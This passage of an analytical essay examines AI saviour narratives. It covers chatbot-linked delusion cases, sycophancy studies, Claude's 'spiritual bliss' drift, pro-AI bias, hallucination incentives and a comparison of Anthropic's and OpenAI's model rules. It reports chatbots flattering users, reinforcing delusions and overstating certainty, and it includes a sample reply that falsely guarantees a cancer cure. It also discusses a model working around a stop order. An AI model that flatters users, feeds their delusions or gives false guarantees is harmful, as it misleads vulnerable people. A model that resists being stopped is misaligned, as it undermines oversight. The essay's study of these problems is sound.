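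If, as Bareis and Katzenbach report, four governments told the same story and then chose different policies, the story can't explain the differences. It might still explain what the policies have in common, such as more money for AI research, but so might the fear of falling behind China or lobbying by large companies. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to find a government that faced the same pressures without telling the story, and there may not be one.

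Officials also write justifications after they have made up their minds. The FTC named the plan as a reason for dropping its order against Rytr, but Andrew Ferguson, the chairman at the time, might well have dropped it without any plan. He was one of two commissioners, out of five, who had voted against the original action in 2024, before the plan existed.

Better evidence would come from drafts, minutes and interviews that show what officials believed before they decided. The Commission's reply about von der Leyen's speech is evidence of that kind. It links her forecast to company leaders but doesn't link the budget to the forecast. Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a more flexible budget, as she had said it should. But it had already called for more flexibility in February, three months before the speech.

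## Deployed systems: what chatbots claim and what their written rules require

In 2023 a Belgian man who despaired about climate change took his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza (unrelated to Weizenbaum's program). According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), he had offered to "sacrifice himself" if Eliza would save humanity and the planet through AI. He took the saviour narrative literally. A chatbot that followed the obligation rule would have told him that it could not save anyone.

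### Users who thought they had a mission

Other users came to believe that the mission was their own. In August 2025 the New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who had asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. ChatGPT urged him to warn the authorities, and he did. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero.

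*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the patient's own transcript. He was a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine and then slept for about five hours in six nights. He thought his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT-4o placed him in "a lineage of artists, prophets, weirdos, and genius misfits" and gave him branding advice for spreading his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care, reasoning that would rule out mania in anyone who asked about it.

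He refused the antipsychotic drug that doctors prescribed in the emergency department, partly because of the chatbot's advice. They detained him under mental health law, and his care plan on the ward included the words "no ChatGPT". He recovered over the following weeks. The chatbot also gave him sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused the episode and that nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed, if anything.

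*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding his "mission" before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and bouts of confusion, so doctors had to look for a physical illness too.

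Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films and new technology into their delusions. That is a fair reason not to treat every such case as a new disease. But chatbots reply, unlike films, and Shah and Morrin's patient later described his conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply".

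### Why the cases do not yield a rate

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). People who contact such a group usually already blame the chatbot, and the group cannot count those who used a chatbot for months without trouble.

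Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, PsyPost reports. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients, and that delusions were among the most common problems.

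The 38 patients in the Danish count are 0.07 per cent of the 54,000. By coincidence, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the rate at which chatbots cause delusions. The Danish count misses every patient whose doctor never wrote about chatbots, and the 54,000 include patients who never used one. OpenAI's estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations, not diagnoses, and includes people who would have been ill anyway.

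The Danish records also cannot show whether the problem is growing. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the psychiatrists, told Healthcare in Europe that he had seen only a small part of the problem, but also that part of the increase in such notes was probably due to greater awareness among staff.

Some reviews make the evidence look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its sources as cases, but its Case 21 is an expert letter and Case 22 is a review article. As *The Parallel Consultation* points out, such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

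### Flattery over thousands of messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm. They recruited participants through a survey and the Human Line Project and kept only logs that showed delusions. Nine of the logs contained home-made scientific theories, four contained a belief in supernatural powers, and two contained a need to tell the authorities about a discovery. One user wrote as a prophet who would unify figures from various religions, and tried to create a church. The researchers had no separate category for missions to save the world, so their results do not show how many users had one.

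An AI model labelled 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When people checked a sample of the messages it had flagged under various labels, they agreed in about two-thirds of cases, so percentages like this one may be too high.

Flattery can persuade a sensible person because agreement is normally evidence that an idea is right. Suppose Brooks had first given his idea a 1 per cent chance of being right and assumed that ChatGPT was twice as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Ten agreements would then raise his estimate to about 91 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is no evidence at all, and his estimate should stay at 1 per cent.

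Chandra and colleagues built a formal model of this process. In their simulations, even perfectly rational users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them can become confident in something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements does not fully prevent this, because the chatbot can still choose the truths that suit the user.

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in Science in 2026 that AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

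Long conversations may make all this worse. In Moore's logs, conversations tended to last longer after a message that attributed grand significance to the user, and more than twice as long after one that expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, and users who are already engrossed may be more likely both to receive such messages and to keep typing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting into delusion over days or weeks, which a test of single replies would miss.

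### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, nearly all the conversations soon turned to consciousness. By the thirtieth turn, most were about cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which the model had a task or role.

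A slight tendency may be enough to cause this drift, because each copy responds to the other. If each message were 5 per cent more mystical than the last (an invented figure), the conversation would be more than four times as mystical after thirty messages. The finding shows that a long exchange can drift without a deluded user pushing it. It is poor evidence of a saviour complex, since the copies of Opus 4 mostly exchanged thanks and did not offer to rescue anyone. Anthropic has since included unprompted spiritual talk among the traits it scores in later models.

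### AI as the answer, and too sure of it

Language models seem to favour AI when asked for advice. In "Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models" (2026), Benaya Trabelsi, Jonathan Shaki and Sarit Kraus found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often, and that commercial models did so almost every time. AI may sometimes be the best choice, so the recommendations alone do not prove a bias. Their salary test is more convincing because salaries can be checked. Commercial models overestimated pay for AI jobs by about 10 percentage points more than for similar jobs outside AI.

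Models also tend to overstate research findings. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. These summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, and asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The error can be as small as a change of tense. A model might change "the drug reduced symptoms", which describes one trial, to "the drug reduces symptoms", which the woman with cancer would reasonably take to include her.

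In OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues partly blame such overconfidence on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know"; a 10 per cent chance earns 0.1 points. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90 per cent confident.

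OpenAI reports that on a factual test, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older model scores slightly higher under the usual method, which counts only correct answers.

### A promise in 55 languages

Vendors' claims can matter even more than a model's own, because officials may have no other information. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an American emergency call centre that had begun using automatic translation for text messages to 911. The service advertised 55 languages, and a local news report suggested that people who speak little English would soon be able to contact 911 without worrying about being understood.

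The software company had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. Its representative said the aim was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether responses were faster. Two visitors tried the system in their own languages, and both ran into difficulties. The only form of Arabic it was supposed to handle was Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. People who text the centre don't learn that a machine is translating their words.

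One visit and two languages cannot show how often the system fails, and Court and colleagues never knew for certain which model it used. But they showed that software may support Nepali and still fail the Nepali speakers who need it. Human interpreters were already available by phone and helped with about 4,000 calls in 2024, so anyone who texts because of the advertisement may get worse help than by calling. A vendor that followed the sponsor rule would publish the error rate for each language, tested on real messages.

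### What the written rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. The table paraphrases the parts of each that bear on the non-messianic stance. The Model Spec column draws on the 2025 versions; Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists their headings.

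| Subject | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Show neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports | Express uncertainty when it matters; a confident wrong answer is the worst kind |
| Commitments | Do what it says it will do, and report honestly what it did | Do not lie; do not overstep the task |
| Dependence | Encourage only reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Do not flatter; support the user's ties to other people |
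| Power | Do not seek unauthorised power or undermine human oversight | Do not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown |
| Last safeguard | It is not the only safeguard against misuse | Warn of imminent harm, but take no action outside the conversation without permission |
| Large problems | Care about solving them | Do not act directly to benefit humanity unless told to |

Both companies' written rules come close to the certainty rule. Neither company specifically forbids promising a cure, but such a promise would express more confidence than a model could have.

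The largest difference is in the last row. OpenAI lets the model consider the good of humanity when interpreting its instructions, but not make that good its own project, which is almost exactly the rescuer rule. Anthropic wants Claude to understand how much good it could do, and writes that copies of Claude "could run experiments to defeat diseases that have plagued us for millennia" and help lift billions of people out of poverty. It adds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which is the argument about the harm of doing nothing.

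This does not break the rescuer rule, although it sounds like the saviour narrative. Anthropic writes "could" and "might", which is more careful than its chief executive was on video. It describes Claude as a participant in the work and puts human oversight above Claude's other values, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". That phrase addresses the weakness of corrigible designs that defer only when in doubt. Under these rules, the drug-laboratory agent could argue for its trial but not order one without approval.

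A model that cares a great deal about curing disease still has a reason to resent, or at least work around, an order to stop, while a model without that aim does not. Anthropic answers that narrow rules can have broad side effects. For example, if it trained Claude to always recommend professional help, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. Both arguments are plausible, and neither document contains the evidence to decide between them.

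Anthropic also describes its mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". No company can ensure that alone, and the same is true of the goal in OpenAI's charter. The Decoder objects to the constitution's references to Claude's "wellbeing" and "sense of self" because they may encourage vulnerable people to treat a chatbot as conscious. The cases of delusion make this a reasonable concern, though few users in crisis will have read the document.

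### Whether models follow the rules

Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude generate training examples from it. But the company concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". At OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and present tests to measure how well models follow it.

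Training can lead a chatbot to break its developer's written rules, as happened with OpenAI's rule against flattery. The rule was in the Model Spec by February 2025, but in April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company explained that it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

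Newer models may do better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is an audit that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. One research assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation was full of "delusion reinforcement", while another noted that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses. But GPT-5 sometimes kept entertaining ideas it could have shut down, and Moore and colleagues found flattery and delusions in GPT-5 logs too.

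### Three answers to the patient

The woman with cancer asks whether her treatment will cure her. Suppose that about one in five patients like her recover. A chatbot could give her a guarantee:

> Yes, this treatment will cure you. Stay with me, do what I tell you, and I will get you through this.

It could give her nothing but a disclaimer:

> I'm an AI and can't give medical advice. Every case is different and nothing is certain. Please speak to your doctor.

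Or it could give her the odds, with their limits and something to do next:

> It may, but the odds are against it. Of every 100 people treated for this cancer at your stage, about 20 had no sign of it five years later. I haven't seen your scans, and your own chances could be better or worse. Your oncologist can tell you whether that figure fits you, what the treatment will put you through and what the alternatives are. I can help you write out your questions.

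| Answer | Certainty rule | Obligation rule | Rescuer rule | The companies' written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it, by making her depend on the chatbot | Breaks both |
| Disclaimer | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Falls short of both |
| Odds | Keeps it, if the figure is right | Keeps it | Keeps it | Fits both |

The sponsor rule is missing because it applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, not to the chatbot's reply.

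A system can follow every rule of the non-messianic stance and still be useless, because the stance allows it to give a bare disclaimer instead of the odds. The companies' documents do distinguish between these responses. Anthropic rejects help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", and OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer. Anyone who adopts the stance needs to add a duty like the doctor's obligation of means, which requires reasonable care and skill but not a cure.

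Giving the odds also has risks. If the chatbot made up the figure of 20 in 100, the disclaimer would have been better, and OpenAI's ranking likewise puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer. The chatbot should therefore name the study its figure comes from, or say it has no reliable figure. Some patients also don't want to hear a number. She asked a direct question, but a considerate doctor might first check how much she wants to know, and a chatbot could do the same.

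She may also keep asking over several nights, hoping for a yes. Brooks asked more than 50 times. A chatbot that gives her the odds at first but later guarantees the outcome has failed her, and its developer would discover this only by testing conversations as long as hers.
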